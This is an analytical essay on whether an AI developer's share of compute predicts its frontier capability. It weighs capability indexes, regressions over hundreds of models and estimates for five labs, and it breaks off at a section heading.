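# Does an actor's share of AI compute predict its share of frontier AI capability?

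## What would it mean for compute share to predict capability?

AI developers need large amounts of computing power, or compute, to build and run their systems. A developer with more compute can train bigger models on more data, test more research ideas and serve more customers. Compute also comes from physical chips in large buildings, so a government can measure it more easily than talent or good ideas. For both reasons, some proposals to keep power over AI from concentrating would cap the share of compute that any company or state may hold.

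A cap of this kind spreads capability only if actors with more compute also tend to have more capability. If an actor with a tenth of the world's AI compute could build better models than an actor with half of it, equalising chip holdings would do little to equalise what the actors' models can do. The proposals therefore rest on the empirical claim that an actor's share of compute predicts its share of capability. Its terms need to be defined before anyone can test it, because "compute" can mean at least three different quantities and "share of capability" has no definition.

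### What counts as an actor's compute

Compute is measured in FLOP, each of which is one arithmetic operation on a computer. Most FLOP counts in public discussion refer to training, which adjusts a model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output; a large model has hundreds of billions or more). In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the model learns to predict huge quantities of text. In the second, called post-training, developers shape its skills and behaviour, largely through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes reinforcement learning as the stage that teaches models to solve science problems, write code and act as helpful assistants. Inference means running the trained model to answer questions or carry out tasks.

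A model's pretraining compute is roughly six times its number of parameters times the number of tokens (word fragments) in its training data. The factor of six arises because, for each token, each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes a prediction and about four when the training process works out the correction. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of data therefore needs about 6 × 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP). *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) uses this rule to estimate the compute of 809 language models. The estimates exclude post-training and all experiments that came before the pretraining run.

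FLOP measure work done over a period. Analysts measure capacity by counting chips. Because large fleets mix chips of several makes, they convert the total into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same combined peak speed. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second at its peak. A fleet of 100,000 H100s running at 40% of peak for 100 days would perform about 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP.

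The narrowest measure of an actor's compute is the FLOP used in the final training run of the model it released. R&D compute is a broader measure that also includes experiments, data generation and abandoned runs. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes researchers as coming up with ideas and using R&D compute to test them. The broadest measure is all the compute the actor uses, including what it uses to serve customers.

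A company's total compute, its R&D compute and the compute it uses for final training runs differ a lot in size. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) cite an estimate in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that final training runs took only about 10% of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024. Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that most of Anthropic's $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026 went to R&D and less than a third to serving customers. If a company used two-thirds of its compute for R&D and a tenth of that for final training runs, those runs would account for about 7% of its total compute.

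An actor can therefore rank low on one measure and high on another. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies log every workload on their chips and disclose the breakdown. Its example disclosures show capabilities R&D taking 66% of compute at one company and 20% at another that is deliberately slowing down. If the first company had a third of the second's chips, it would still have slightly more compute for capabilities R&D (22 units against 20). Running finished models has also become part of R&D, which blurs the categories. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's report from July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months.

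This makes it harder to draw policy from the evidence. A cap would most naturally apply to the widest quantity, which is what a count of chips measures, but most statistical work on capability uses the narrowest because outsiders can estimate it.

### Putting capability on a scale

Researchers measure capability with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored questions or tasks. Any one benchmark is useful only for a while. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI compute and progress, points out that a bad model and an extremely bad one both score 0%, and a good model and an extremely good one both score 100%. To address this, the group's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines 41 benchmarks into a single scale, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The index works somewhat like the Elo ratings of chess players, but it rates the benchmarks as well as the models.

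Each model gets one number, its index I. Each benchmark gets two, a difficulty D and a slope s. The score that a model should get on a benchmark is a logistic (S-shaped) function of the difference between index and difficulty:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × (I − D)))

A model's expected score on a benchmark is 50% when the model's index equals the benchmark's difficulty. The slope determines how fast the expected score changes around that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the example of WeirdML and ARC-AGI, which both have a difficulty of 145.4. On WeirdML, with a slope of 0.08, a model with an index of 140 should score 39% and a model with an index of 150 should score 59%. On ARC-AGI, with a slope of 0.21, the same two models should score 25% and 72%. Raising the expected score from 20% to 80% takes about 35 index points on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI.

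Epoch AI can't observe indexes, difficulties or slopes directly, so it estimates them all at once by finding the values that best fit the recorded scores. Overlaps in which models took which tests make it possible to compare models that have no test in common. Suppose an old model and a middling one both took an easy test, while the middling model and a new one both took a hard test. The middling model's two results show how much harder the second test is, which puts the old and new models on the same scale. The first version of the method, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), used 1,324 scores covering 179 models and 38 benchmarks.

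Epoch AI calculates the index only from the scores, without assuming how capability relates to release date, developer or compute. This makes the index usable here, because if compute were built into it, a correlation between the two would not be evidence that compute predicts capability.

The index still has weaknesses. It combines many skills into one number, and Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude models did better than their overall level would predict on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images. A model's score can also depend on how much inference compute the tester allowed. Because the estimates are uncertain, a two-point gap between models such as OpenAI's o1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro means little. Epoch AI puts o1 at 142.7, with a 90% interval from 140.9 to 143.7, and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 144.6, with an interval from 142.6 to 147.3.

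An alternative to benchmarks is pretraining loss, which measures how badly a pretrained model predicts text it has not seen. Kaplan notes that it does not depend on the reinforcement learning stage. That makes it a cleaner research tool, but it also misses whatever an actor gains in post-training.

### Why nobody has a share of capability

The formula uses only the difference between I and D, so adding 1,000 to every index and every difficulty leaves each expected score unchanged, as does doubling them all and halving the slopes. The zero and the unit are therefore conventions. Epoch AI fixes them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (2025) at 150. According to its *FAQ*, absolute values are meaningless, there is no maximum, and only comparisons between models are informative.

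Calculating a share of capability requires a true zero and a total, and the ECI has neither. Three scales give different ratios between the capabilities of GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and none of these ratios is more correct than the others. On the ECI, the ratio is 1.15. On the scale that Ho and colleagues first used, where zero is the difficulty of an easy benchmark, the models score 2.65 and 1.81, a ratio of 1.46. Cunningham and colleagues define capability as the exponential of the ECI, for convenience in their equations, which makes the ratio about 485 million.

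Three substitutes for a share of capability are meaningful. The first is the gap in index points between two actors' best models. Dividing that gap by the speed of the frontier (the most capable models at each date) gives a catch-up lag, the time a follower needs to reach what the leader has already shown. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that do not reason at length before answering. A 7-point gap is a lag of six months at the faster pace and fourteen months at the slower one, so the lag depends on the speed of the field as well as the distance between the two actors.

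The remaining substitute is a ratio of effective compute, which is how many times more compute the follower, using its present methods, would need to match the leader. Explaining this ratio takes two formulas, which are also used in most of the quantitative argument about compute and capability.

### Effective compute and the logarithmic rule

Two developers can spend the same number of FLOP and end up with quite different models, because one has better algorithms or better data. Cunningham and colleagues define algorithmic efficiency, A, as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. A developer that needs half as much compute as its rival for the same result has twice the rival's A. Multiply A by the physical training compute, C, and the product is effective compute:

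E = A × C

An essay from Epoch AI plots capability against the logarithm of training compute, and the points lie roughly on a rising line. Better methods shift the line to the left, so the same capability takes less compute. By most estimates A, the multiplier for these better methods, grows several-fold a year across the field. But a comparison of actors at one date depends on the ratio between one actor's A and another's, the private multiplier.

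The second formula describes the line itself:

I = k × ln(E) + constant

Multiplying effective compute by a given factor adds the same number of ECI points, whatever the starting level. Cunningham and colleagues regressed the ECI on the logarithm of training compute across the models in Epoch AI's data and got a slope k of about 6.5 points per unit of natural logarithm. That is about 15 points for each tenfold increase in compute and 4.5 points for each doubling.

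That figure may well be too high for a comparison between actors. Later models have tended to have both more compute and better methods, so in a regression across models of different dates, the slope for compute can include gains that came from the methods. Ho and colleagues tried to avoid this by comparing models of different sizes within one family, where the training recipe is the same. They had enough data for only three families, all from Meta's Llama series. The slopes ranged from 0.12 to 0.20 on their original scale, with an average of 0.168. Converted roughly, using the positions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 on both scales, that average is about 4 ECI points per natural-log unit of compute, or 9 per tenfold increase and under 3 per doubling. The true value could easily be a third lower than 6.5, or lower still.

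Both formulas also assume that a better method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. The evidence for that is weak, and Cunningham and colleagues state it as a caveat to their own use of the slope. As a first approximation the formulas still do a lot of work. Subtract one actor's index from another's and the constant drops out:

lead = k × [ln(C₁/C₂) + ln(A₁/A₂)]

If two actors have equally good methods and one has trained with twice the compute of the other, the larger actor has two-thirds of their joint compute. The second term is then zero, and the larger actor leads by 6.5 × ln 2, or about 4.5 points. Where the smaller actor's model scores 50%, the larger actor's should score about 72% on a benchmark like ARC-AGI and 59% on one like WeirdML. Epoch AI estimates that, when the index came out, 5 points corresponded to a doubling of METR's time horizon (the length of task,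 in human working time, that a model completes half the time), so the leader could handle tasks a little under twice as long. At 14 points a year, the follower is about four months behind. These are real advantages, but "twice the capability" doesn't accurately describe any of them. The lead is about as wide as the 90% interval around Gemini 2.5 Pro's score, so comparing a single pair of models could not reliably show whether the rule had held.

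Larger imbalances look like this, still with equal methods. The lag assumes the steeper slope and a frontier that rises 14 points a year.

| Ratio of training compute | Larger actor's share of the two | Lead at k = 6.5 | Lead at k = 4 | Catch-up lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 1 | 67% | 4.5 points | 2.8 points | 4 months |
| 4 to 1 | 80% | 9 points | 5.5 points | 8 months |
| 10 to 1 | 91% | 15 points | 9 points | 13 months |
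| 100 to 1 | 99% | 30 points | 18 points | 26 months |

Going from 67% of compute to 80% adds as many points to an actor's lead as going from an even split to 67%. Near the top of the range, a few more percentage points of share greatly change the ratio of the actor's compute to its rival's. Share is therefore an awkward predictor of the lead even when the rule holds perfectly, and it is a worse one with more than two actors. An actor with 30% of all compute leads by about one point if its strongest rival has 25%, but by about seven if it faces seven rivals with 10% each. The ratio to the strongest rival predicts the lead, and a cap on share limits that ratio only indirectly.

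### Two claims about compute

The claim that compute drives AI capability can mean that the frontier has risen over time mainly because developers have used more and more compute, or that the actors with more compute at a given date have better models. The case for a cap depends on the second claim, but much of the best-known evidence concerns the first.

Mertens and colleagues estimated both, using scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, for models released between late 2022 and early 2025. They measured how much of the variation in scores was associated with compute, with progress shared across the field and with the identity of the developer. At the frontier, compute accounts for 80–90% of performance. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. The training compute of the top models rose nearly 5,000-fold over the period, while shared progress made compute 7.5 times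 as effective. Capability depends on the logarithms of these increases, which are 8.5 and 2.0, so compute contributes about four-fifths of the total. Across all 809 models, however, compute explains only 32% of the variation in scores, and among major developers 45%. Company-specific effects explain between 14% and 34%, depending on the sample. Even the 32% and 45% figures pool models released over more than two years, so they don't cleanly test whether compute predicts who leads at a given moment.

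Mertens and colleagues conclude from the frontier result that no firm or country is likely to sustain dominance without superior access to compute. This would make compute a cap on capability, since an actor denied superior compute could not stay far ahead. But the conclusion applies a finding about change over time to differences between actors. A 5,000-fold rise in compute can outweigh every difference in method over the years without showing how two leading developers compare when their compute differs by a factor of two.

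Long time series also make it hard to isolate the effect of compute, because any two quantities that grow steadily will correlate closely, whether or not one causes the other. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) notes that METR's time horizon and compute have both grown exponentially since 2019. In its model, investment in compute also leads to better algorithms, which makes the effects of the two harder to separate. Studies of progress over time may also assume away differences between labs. One earlier model gave every lab the same software quality at any given date, an assumption its own creator calls "clearly false" in the Epoch AI essay.

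A study can correctly attribute all progress over time to compute even when the developer with more compute is behind. In an invented example, two developers each multiply their training compute by ten every year. The first always has twice as much compute as the second, but the second's methods are always three times as efficient. Both gain 15 points a year, all from compute, and the second always leads by 6.5 × ln(3/2), or 2.6 points. If a cap then cut the first developer's compute to the second's level, the second developer's lead would grow to about 7 points.

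## How closely has compute tracked capability so far?

The simplest test is to rank developers by compute and by capability at about the same time and see whether the rankings agree. Developers rarely disclose which chips they have, so outsiders must estimate their compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) does this for five American labs: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX). The estimates cover all the compute each lab was using at the end of 2025, whether for research, training or serving customers.

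### Five labs, ranked twice

Together, the five labs used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. The table shows each lab's share and its best ECI score in early July 2026, as Epoch AI published it. The ranges are 90% intervals.

| Lab | Compute, December 2025 (H100-equivalents) | Share of the five | Best model, July 2026 | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 (1.25–2.19 million) | 28% | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.3 (158.4–170.3) |
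| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 (1.01–2.55 million) | 26% | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 155.1 (152.5–163.0) |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 (0.84–1.72 million) | 19% | Claude Fable 5 | 161.0 (158.2–169.2) |
| Meta | 996,000 (0.61–1.64 million) | 16% | Muse Spark | 154.6 (151.1–162.4) |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 (0.55–0.70 million) | 10% | Grok 4.3 Beta | 148.9 (146.2–155.3) |

Only Google DeepMind and Anthropic change places between the two rankings. Spearman's rank correlation puts a number on the agreement:

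ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here d is the difference between a lab's two ranks and n is the number of labs. ρ is 1 when the two orders match exactly and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. For these five labs, the squared differences add up to 2, so ρ is 0.9. If capability were unrelated to compute, the orders would match at least this closely about 4% of the time, in 5 of the 120 possible orders.

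This apparently strong rank correlation depends on small gaps between ECI scores. OpenAI leads Anthropic by 0.3 points and Google leads Meta by 0.5, while each score is uncertain by several points. If both pairs swapped places, ρ would fall to 0.5, which chance alone would match or beat more than a fifth of the time. The compute ranking is at least as uncertain, since Google DeepMind could have had far more compute than OpenAI or less than Anthropic. SpaceXAI's place at the bottom is the most certain position in the table, and it accounts for most of the correlation. The correlation between ECI scores and the logarithm of compute is 0.79 with SpaceXAI and 0.37 without it.

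The logarithmic rule fits the sizes of the gaps less well than their order. OpenAI had 1.1 times as much compute as Google DeepMind, which at 6.5 points per natural-log unit predicts a lead of 0.6 points, but the actual lead was 6.2. The rule also underestimates OpenAI's lead over SpaceXAI (6.8 points predicted, 12.4 actual) and overestimates its lead over Anthropic (2.5 predicted, 0.3 actual).

The rule applies to training compute, and a lab's total compute is only a rough stand-in for that. But training compute can also be a poor predictor of capability. Epoch AI estimates that xAI trained Grok 4 (July 2025) with about 5 × 10^26 FLOP and that OpenAI trained GPT-5 (August 2025) with about 6.6 × 10^25. With nearly eight times the compute and equal methods, Grok 4 should have led by about 13 points, but it scored 147.1 and GPT-5 scored 150.0. If the compute estimates, which Epoch AI labels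 speculative, are right, OpenAI's private multiplier over xAI was about 12.

The correlation is much weaker on a different index from two months later, the "Intelligence Index", which the firm Artificial Analysis compiles from its own benchmark tests. In the ranking of 4 September 2026 (Artificial Analysis, 2026), Anthropic came first, followed by OpenAI, Meta, SpaceXAI and Google, with two Chinese developers also above Google. The rank correlation with compute is 0.2, and a correlation at least that high would occur by chance 39% of the time.

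SpaceXAI, which had the least compute of the five labs, rose from last place to near the top in about four months. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave its Grok 4.6 a score of 61, which was 23 points above Grok 4.3, level with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and two points behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.

It later lost that position. On a later version of the index, which combines nine evaluations and emphasizes long agentic tasks, Grok 4.6 scores 31. In early December 2026, the best model on the firm's SpaceXAI page scores 35 and the best on its Meta page scores 44, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which already has a successor, scores 57. Those three labs are again ranked in the order of their compute. New rivals and new tests both contributed to the change, but the scores don't show how much each contributed.

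Release dates also affect the rankings. In July, Google's best model dated from February and Anthropic's from June. At 14 points a year, the frontier rises about 4 points between those releases, which is most of the 6-point gap between the two models.

The compute figures go out of date even faster. OpenAI's fleet grew from 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 to 386,000 at the end of 2024 and 1.7 million at the end of 2025, so an estimate made in December may be far off by the following summer. Labs also rent capacity to each other. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), SpaceXAI agreed in the spring to rent its whole Colossus 1 data centre, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, to Anthropic. That deal alone would raise the ratio of Anthropic's compute to SpaceXAI's from 1.9 to 4.7, but SpaceXAI was expanding its Colossus 2 site at the same time.

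Total compute includes the chips that serve customers, which do much less to improve the next model. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between R&D and inference in 2025, which gave it about 870,000 H100-equivalents for R&D. If Anthropic put two-thirds of its compute into R&D, in line with its accounts for the first half of 2026, it had about 790,000. OpenAI's lead in R&D compute was then a ratio of 1.1, which fits the two labs' near tie in July better than the 1.5 ratio in total compute.

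Even with better estimates, part of the correlation between compute and capability would arise because good models bring in money, which labs spend on compute. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and Epoch AI reports that the company's compute spending was due to double in the following quarter. Labs with more compute would therefore tend to have good models even if extra compute did nothing for capability. The correlation overstates what a cap on compute would do, because a cap works only through the effect of compute on capability.

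With five data points and all these sources of error, the true link between compute and capability could be strong or weak. But the comparison is evidence against a link so rigid that a lab with about a third of the leader's compute could not match the leader's capability even briefly.

### Chips owned and chips used

A ranking by chips owned would look very different from the one above. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little hardware and rent most of their compute from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. Google owned roughly 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, about a quarter of the world total. But about half of Google's machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, which rents chips to outside customers and runs Gemini models for business clients. DeepMind shares the other half with internal systems such as content recommendation. Meta owned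 about 2.3 million H100-equivalents, and outside analysts thought that recommender systems for ads and posts used around half of its compute in mid-2025.

Counting compute owned by parent companies, Google owns the most of the five labs, followed by Meta and then SpaceXAI, with OpenAI and Anthropic tied for last. The rank correlation between compute owned and July ECI scores is about −0.6.

Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If a government capped how much compute a company could own, the cap would apply to those five companies, but OpenAI and Anthropic, the two labs with the best models in July, could still rent from several of them at once. To limit those labs, the government would have to cap how much compute a company uses, including what it rents.

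Use is harder to observe, and the quality of the estimates varies by lab. OpenAI's estimate is among the most reliable because the company disclosed the power capacity of its data centres, which was 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converted that power into chips by assuming a mix of Nvidia models, and got a similar answer from reports that OpenAI had spent $16 billion on cloud computing that year. The evidence for Anthropic is an internal OpenAI memo, which put Anthropic at 1.4 gigawatts, and the known size of one large Amazon campus. SpaceXAI's compute is mostly in two well-studied data centres. For Google DeepMind and Meta, Epoch AI had to guess how the parent company divides its chips, so the intervals are wide.

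Compute totals would depend on some arbitrary choices even if every chip were counted correctly. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) converts chips to H100-equivalents using each chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, so a million of Google's TPUv7 chips count as 2.3 million H100s regardless of how fast they run in practice. The totals for OpenAI and Anthropic probably leave out the chips that cloud companies use to run the two labs' models for their own cloud customers. Including those chips might add around 25% to each total.

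An actor's share also depends on the denominator. OpenAI's 28% of the five-lab total was 10–15% of all AI compute operating worldwide. The five labs together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute, with the rest going to smaller developers, open models, recommender systems and other uses. A 20% cap on any actor's share of that compute would not have constrained any of the five labs in 2025.

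### A regression on 809 models

Five labs are too few to separate compute from everything else that differs between them. Mertens and colleagues had far more data, and they fitted a single equation to all 809 of their models:

ln(y / (1 − y)) = constant + β × log₁₀(C) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

In this equation, y is the model's score on MMLU-Pro, corrected for guessing, and C is its training compute. The left-hand side is the log-odds of the score. Using log-odds stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where each additional percentage point takes more compute. The models are grouped into three periods of nine to twelve months. The period effect is the same for all models in a period and captures progress shared across the field. The developer effect is the same for all of a developer's models and captures what Mertens and colleagues call "secret sauce": better data, better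 engineering, or the use of stronger models as teachers. The residual is specific to each model.

The estimate of β is 0.79, so ten times as much compute multiplies the odds by e^0.79, or 2.2. That would take a model from 50% to 69%. Doubling its compute would take it from 50% to 56%.

The formula 10^(effect/β) converts the other effects into compute, giving the factor by which a developer would have to multiply its compute to get the same gain. The finding that shared progress made compute 7.5 times as effective comes from the period effect between the first and last spans, which is 0.69, since 10^(0.69/0.79) is about 7.5.

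The same conversion gives a difference of up to 61 times in how efficiently developers use compute. This figure is easy to misread because Mertens and colleagues measure each developer against a group of small developers, and the factors near 61 belong to Microsoft and Nvidia. DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, gets 2.3. The published coefficients imply factors of about 5 for Meta, 6 for Google, 9 for Anthropic, 10 for OpenAI and 13 for xAI, so these five labs differ from one another by less than a factor of three. Even those differences are uncertain, because the estimates for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are too imprecise to distinguish any of the three statistically from the small developers.

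Some of the measured efficiency may also reflect skill at one test. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* warns that developers can optimise their models for particular benchmarks, and makers of open models may do so more aggressively. A developer that trained its models for questions like those in MMLU-Pro would appear unusually efficient with compute in this regression.

Models from the same firm also differ widely in how efficiently they use compute. Among models from the ten main developers, after adjusting for compute, period and developer, those at the 90th percentile use compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th. That gap is about 1.3 in log-odds, while doubling a model's compute adds 0.24. The spread among one firm's models is therefore more than five times the advantage a lab would get from having twice its rival's compute.

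Mertens and colleagues divided up the variation in scores using a Shapley decomposition, a method from game theory. It adds compute, period and developer to the equation in every possible order, records how much each one improves the fit when it enters, and averages the results. The order matters because the factors overlap. Some developers may have both more compute and better methods, and the data alone cannot separate the two effects. The decomposition divides the overlap by a fixed rule, so its percentages describe how scores vary and do not estimate what would happen if a developer had less compute.

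Across the full sample, compute explains 32% of the variation in scores. The largest part, 47%, is specific to individual models, partly because of how the sample was built. Most of the data came from a public leaderboard for open models, where 211 base models account for 770 of the entries because many people had fine-tuned the same few systems. Mertens and colleagues assigned each fine-tuned version the training data of its base model. Two versions of one base model are therefore recorded as having the same compute, so compute cannot explain any difference between their scores.

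### Large models from major developers

Most of the 809 models aren't relevant to the question of who leads. The most relevant subsample is the 61 models that make up the larger half, by training compute, of those from major developers. It includes every OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI model in the data.

| Sample | Models | Variation left unexplained | Score after doubling compute, from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
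| All developers | 809 | 47% | 56% |
| Major developers | 122 | 36% | 57% |
| Major developers, smaller half | 61 | 32% | 58% |
| Major developers, larger half | 61 | 39% | 53–54% |

Among the large models, extra compute raises scores less. The slope β is 0.47, and doubling compute adds three or four percentage points to the score of a model at 50%. Compute, period and developer together explain 61% of the variation. Across all the samples, shared progress explains at least 3% and developer effects at least 14%, so compute alone can explain no more than about 44% among the large models.

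In this group, the coefficients imply that moving from the first period to the last had about the same effect as a 50-fold increase in compute, compared with 7.5-fold in the full sample. A lab that trained a large model in early 2025 could have matched a model from early 2023 with a small fraction of the compute by using what the field had learned in between.

The flatter slope may be misleading for two reasons. With only 61 models, the estimate is rough, and its difference from the full-sample figure could be chance. Random errors in the compute figures also flatten the slope by spreading models out along the compute axis. Outsiders know least about the compute used for the large closed models, so the true effect of compute among them may well be stronger than 0.47.

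Because the equation gives each developer its own effect, the slope, β, comes mainly from comparing larger and smaller models by the same developer. It estimates how much more capability a given lab gets when it uses more compute, which is slightly different from what a ranking of labs measures. This is arguably the better quantity for assessing a cap, since a cap would make a lab use less compute than it otherwise would. But even if β is large, a lab can trail a rival that has less compute and a larger developer effect.

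### What the 80–90% figure compares

The headline finding, that compute explains 80–90% of performance at the frontier, comes from two models. Mertens and colleagues took the top scorers of the first and last periods, Meta's Llama 2 70B and OpenAI's GPT-4.5, and used the fitted equation to calculate how much each factor contributed to their scores. Compute accounts for 77% of Llama 2 70B's performance and 88% of GPT-4.5's.

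Percentages of this kind depend on where one starts counting, because the logarithm of compute has no natural zero. Compared with a tiny model, GPT-4.5 owes nearly everything to compute. Compared with another frontier model, it may owe compute very little. The difference between the two models is easier to interpret, and Mertens and colleagues break that down as well:

| Source of the change from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Log-odds |
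|---|---|
| Compute, from 10^23.9 to 10^27.6 FLOP | +2.9 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 |
| Developer, from Meta to OpenAI | +0.3 |
| The individual models | −1.3 |
| Total, from a score of 30.2% to 84.6% | +2.5 |

The parts differ slightly from the total because of rounding. Compute accounts for more than the whole improvement. GPT-4.5 was disappointing for its size. Relative to the rest of OpenAI's models, it did much worse than Llama 2 70B did relative to the rest of Meta's, and the shortfall is equivalent to cutting compute by a factor of about 44.

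If two labs release models in the same period and one has twice the compute of the other, its compute advantage adds 0.24 to the log-odds and shared progress adds nothing. The difference in developer effects could easily be larger, since the gap between Meta's and OpenAI's is already 0.3. So although compute accounts for most of the progress since 2023 in this equation, it plays a minor role in determining which of two similar labs is ahead. A hundredfold compute advantage, which adds 1.6 to the log-odds, would be much harder to offset with better methods.

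Even as a statement about growth over time, the 80–90% result uses a compute figure for GPT-4.5 that is almost certainly too high. Mertens and colleagues found no disclosed figures for the large closed models, so they took estimates for 16 of them from the website LifeArchitect.ai, and they acknowledge that these are very uncertain. The estimate for GPT-4.5 is 10^27.6 FLOP, or about 4 × 10^27. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI had 386,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024. Running at 40% of peak speed, all of them would have needed about ten months to do that much computation, leaving none for research or ChatGPT. OpenAI had begun that year with about a quarter as many chips, and it released GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Public estimates for other labs have also been too high, as Anthropic has disclosed for its own models.

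The finding still holds after correcting this. If GPT-4.5 used a tenth as much compute, compute's contribution falls from 2.9 to 2.1, which is still more than four-fifths of the improvement.

The robustness check has a more serious problem. Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the 16 models, which makes DeepSeek V3 the top scorer of the last period, at 73.2%. They report that compute still dominates, with a contribution of +1.5. (The printed total of +2.5 seems to be a mistake, since the two scores imply a rise of about 1.8 and the listed parts add up to 1.2.) But DeepSeek V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only a fraction of its parameters for each token. The rule of six operations per parameter per token should count only the parameters in use, and the study's figure of 10^25.8 FLOP is consistent with counting all of them. Epoch AI puts the May 2025 version of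 DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek built on top of V3, at 4 × 10^24 FLOP, about a sixteenth of the study's figure for V3.

With that lower figure, compute contributes about 0.55 of the 1.8 rise, or 30%. Better methods, whether shared or private, would then explain most of the gap between the best open models of 2023 and early 2025. This correction is rough because it changes one model's compute and leaves the rest of the regression unchanged, but it means the finding that compute dominates at the frontier depends on the closed models, whose compute figures are the least certain in the data.

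Mertens and colleagues find that methods matter more than compute below the frontier. They tracked the smallest model from a major developer that could score 15% on MMLU-Pro. Google's Flan UL2 took 10^23.1 FLOP, and Nvidia's later Minitron 4B took 10^21.4, a 50-fold reduction. Progress shared across developers and differences between developers contributed about equally to this reduction. When they included small developers, the reduction was nearly 8,000-fold.

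### One benchmark and no reasoning models

All of these results come from MMLU-Pro, so Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis with MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition-style mathematics problems, and found the same broad pattern. Compute accounted for 75% of the top model's performance in the first period and 73% in the last, whereas its share had grown on MMLU-Pro. Every measure of method was larger than on MMLU-Pro. Shared progress was equivalent to an 11-fold increase in compute instead of 7.5-fold, and the gap between one firm's more and less efficient models was 186-fold instead of 41-fold. Mertens and colleagues suspect that some developers had targeted mathematics. Skills that developers can target in this way seem to depend less on compute than broad knowledge does, although two benchmarks are weak evidence for a general rule.

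The most serious gap is that the study leaves out ten reasoning models, including OpenAI's o1, because the data contain no measure of the inference-time compute they use. That is a sound reason, since counting only training compute would have made these models look more efficient than they were. When Mertens and colleagues put them back, the share of variation attributed to each factor across the whole sample did not change. Progress at the frontier depended less on scale, though compute remained the largest single factor.

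Ten models could have only a limited effect on the result. The sample ends in March 2025, six months after the first reasoning models appeared and before they came to dominate the frontier. The study's last top scorer, GPT-4.5, was a very large model without long reasoning. Reasoning models have since raised the frontier, as measured by the ECI, more than twice as fast as models of that older type did. The best evidence on compute across hundreds of models is therefore about a way of building them that the leading labs have largely stopped using.

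## How fast is the compute needed for a given capability falling?

In the regression by Mertens and colleagues, shared progress made compute 7.5 times as effective between late 2022 and early 2025. Direct estimates of the yearly rate range from about 3 times to about 60 times. At a rate of 3, developers need a third as much training compute each year as the year before to reach the same capability.

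The rate at which the compute needed falls matters a lot for an actor with little compute. Suppose each of its training runs uses a tenth of the compute that the leader used for today's best model. It will match that model in about 25 months if the compute needed falls by a factor of 3 each year, but in under seven months if it falls by a factor of 60.

### How researchers estimate the rate

To estimate the rate from existing models, researchers need to know each model's training compute, capability and release date. Epoch AI's essay on software progress describes two ways of combining these facts.

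The simpler method is to pick a capability level and find each model that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model. The researcher then plots the logarithm of these models' training compute against their release dates and fits a line. If the lowest training compute used to reach a given score falls from 10^25 to 10^24 FLOP in a year, efficiency at that score has risen tenfold. This method requires few assumptions, but few models set a new low at any one level, so a single outlier can change the slope. One published line implies a 30,000-fold efficiency gain per year.

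The alternative is to fit one equation to all the models at once. A basic version adds a time trend to the logarithmic rule:

I = k × ln(C) + g × t + constant

Here t is the release date in years, and g is how many points models gain per year at constant training compute. To gain g points from compute alone, a developer would have to multiply its compute by e^(g/k), so e^(g/k) is the factor by which algorithmic efficiency rises each year.

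The result is very sensitive to k, the slope for compute. Suppose models with constant compute gain 10 ECI points a year. Efficiency then rises 4.7-fold a year if k is 6.5 and 12-fold if k is 4. Nobody knows k to within a third, so the rate can be estimated only roughly.

Equations of this kind usually assume that all labs have equally good methods at any given date. Parker Whitfill, who co-wrote the study of compute slowdowns, argued that this assumption could bias the estimates in either direction. The essay concedes that the true growth rate might be as low as one-ninth of the estimate in one of its author's own papers.

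### Estimates from 3 to 60 times a year

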